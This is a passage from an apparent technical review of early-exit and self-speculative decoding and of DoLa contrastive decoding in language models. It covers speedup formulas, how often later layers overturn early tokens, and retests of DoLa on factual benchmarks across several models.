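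Other methods leave the model unchanged and train only the readout. In *AdaDecode*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a matrix at three middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the model's final output. On a coding test, later layers overturned only about 6 per cent of the tokens to which this readout gave a probability above 0.85. With the model's original readout, few tokens reached that probability, and generation ran at 0.84 times its normal speed.

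Because the learned matrix works much like a tuned lens, the middle layers may have determined the 94 per cent of tokens that survived, or may only have contained enough information to predict them. The figure also excludes tokens below the threshold.

A shortlist of early candidates is more reliable than the top token alone. *FlexEE* (2026) reports that after layer-by-layer training, the final token is often among an earlier layer's top few dozen candidates. The method therefore keeps 30 candidates for Llama 2 models and 80 for Llama 3 models, and later exit layers score only those.

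### Checking the early token

Skipping layers also affects later tokens. Attention in each layer needs the keys and values which that layer computed at earlier positions, and a skipped layer has computed none. Self-speculative decoding avoids this problem by running the skipped layers afterwards, for several tokens at once:

1. The first $E$ layers draft several tokens, one after another.
2. The remaining layers process all the drafted positions in parallel, which takes little longer than processing one.
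3. The model keeps the drafts up to the first one that differs from the final layer's choice, replaces that one, and starts a new draft.

*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) explains that when the model always outputs its top token, a drafted token is accepted only if it leads at both the early layer and the last. Each rejection is then an early leader that later layers overturned, and the text is the same as without early exit. When the model samples its tokens instead, the check can also reject a token that leads at both layers, so the number of rejections is no longer an exact count of reversals.

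In *AdaDecode*, the check reduced generation from 1.64 to 1.51 times normal speed. Without it, only 65 per cent of outputs matched the full model's, because one token that later layers would have overturned can change everything the model writes next.

The speed gained depends heavily on how often drafts survive. If each draft survives with probability $r$, and the model drafts $w$ tokens at a time with the first $E$ of its $L$ layers, Wen and Feng estimate a speedup of

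$$\frac{L\,r\,(1 - r^w)}{(1 - r)(wE + L - E)}$$

For a 32-layer model that drafts eight tokens with its first 10 layers, the formula gives a speedup of 2.0 when the later layers keep 95 per cent of drafted tokens and 1.6 when they keep 90 per cent. At 80 per cent the speedup is 1.04, so overturning one drafted token in five removes almost all of the gain. In the paper's tests, which used trained readouts, Vicuna-7B ran 2.15 times as fast as normal.

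Published acceptance rates can understate how often later layers agree with draft tokens, because the first rejection also discards every draft token after it. If later layers overturn 10 per cent of the draft tokens they check in order, the model keeps an average of 5.1 tokens from a draft of eight and discards the other 36 per cent. This may partly explain why *Pipeline Parallelism is All You Need for Optimized Early-Exit Based Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) finds lower acceptance rates for longer drafts.

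### High agreement can hide frequent reversals

Ordinary text contains many tokens that are easy to predict. In the Hawaii example, "H" needed deep layers, but the next piece of the word, "aw", settled early. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast with tuned lenses. At layer 10, the leading token matched the final token almost twice as often when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective.

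Suppose that 80 of every 100 tokens are easy and match the final choice 99 per cent of the time, while the other 20 match only half the time. Overall agreement is then 89 per cent, even though later layers overturn half of the hard tokens. If the hard tokens are the names, dates and numbers that make a sentence true or false, the average is a poor measure of agreement on facts. The low agreement that Guan and colleagues found is compatible with the high survival rate in *AdaDecode*, because they tested only the answer, while *AdaDecode* counts all confident tokens in a longer text.

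### DoLa and tokens that rise late

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the difference between easy and hard tokens. It observed that LLaMA-7B's predictions for function words had usually stopped changing by the middle layers, while those for names and dates were still changing in the last few. It suggests that the higher layers add factual knowledge. In its illustration, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises only in the later layers.

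DoLa scores each token $v$ by how much its log-probability rises between an earlier layer $M$ and the last layer $L$:

$$S(v) = \begin{cases} \log q_L(v) - \log q_M(v) & \text{if } q_L(v) \ge \alpha \max_u q_L(u) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For each new token, $M$ is the candidate layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. With the usual $\alpha = 0.1$, the condition excludes any token with less than a tenth of the leader's final probability. Some invented probabilities show why this matters:

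| Token | At layer $M$ | At the last layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.06 | 4.1 |

Ordinary decoding would output "Seattle". DoLa correctly ranks "Olympia" above "Seattle", but it outputs "Tacoma", which just passes the cut-off of 0.05 and scores highest because its probability in the earlier layer was almost zero.

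In a model with RMSNorm, the difference between two tokens' scores is the change in their margin:

$$S(a) - S(b) = \frac{D_L}{\rho_L} - \frac{D_M}{\rho_M}$$

DoLa subtracts the early layer's margin from the final layer's, so if the normalisation scale is the same at both layers, only the contribution of the later writes remains. Early exit uses only the early margin, and ordinary decoding uses the sum of the two.

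The cut-off also stops DoLa from changing very confident predictions. If the top token has a final probability above 0.91, every other token has less than a tenth of that and is excluded, so DoLa picks the top token regardless of the earlier layers.

### Later tests of DoLa

In the original tests, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at choosing the factual continuation of a news article from 58.3 to 62.0 per cent. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 64.1 per cent on yes-or-no questions that require reasoning, but fell from 10.8 to 10.5 per cent on school mathematics. DoLa improved LLaMA-65B's accuracy on all three tests, raising it from 51.2 to 54.0 per cent in mathematics.

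Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models, choosing the best settings for each. The table shows some of their results, in per cent without and with DoLa. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Model | TruthfulQA, one right answer | Factual news continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
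| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved on this version of TruthfulQA. Five models didn't change and three got worse.

The retest also found a flaw in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had added up DoLa's scores over the tokens of an answer as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. On a version of TruthfulQA that measures how much probability goes to true answers, Llama 1 7B's score rose from 41 to 64 per cent with the original scoring, but to 52 per cent with correct scoring.

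DoLa may fail on newer models because their early layers contain little useful information to contrast with the output. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low until both began to rise at the same layer. DoLa chooses the layer that differs most from the output, which can be the least informative one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa often selected the earliest layer available. If that layer's probabilities are nearly equal for all tokens, subtracting their logarithms changes every score by about the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

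Huang and colleagues tried to reduce confident errors in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with a simpler contrast, subtracting a fifth of an earlier layer's logits from the final ones. This removed 8.3 per cent of these errors and kept 97.1 per cent of the correct answers. A small effect is likely because a wrong token loses its lead over a rival only if its margin at the earlier layer was more than five times its final margin.

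### When to rely on the early state or the late change

Early exit works when the preceding text nearly determines the next token, as with many function words and the rest of a partly written name. The early state can also be better than the final one when the prompt is misleading, as with the false examples that Halawi and colleagues used. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies early exit to this kind of problem.

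DoLa works when early layers favour a plausible but generic word and later layers add the specific fact. It would also help on the invented Dallas prompt, where later layers raise "Austin" over "Texas". But it also strengthens mistakes that later layers introduce. On the medical questions with a physician's misleading hint, later layers raised the letter the hint suggested, so contrasting them with earlier layers would favour the wrong answer.
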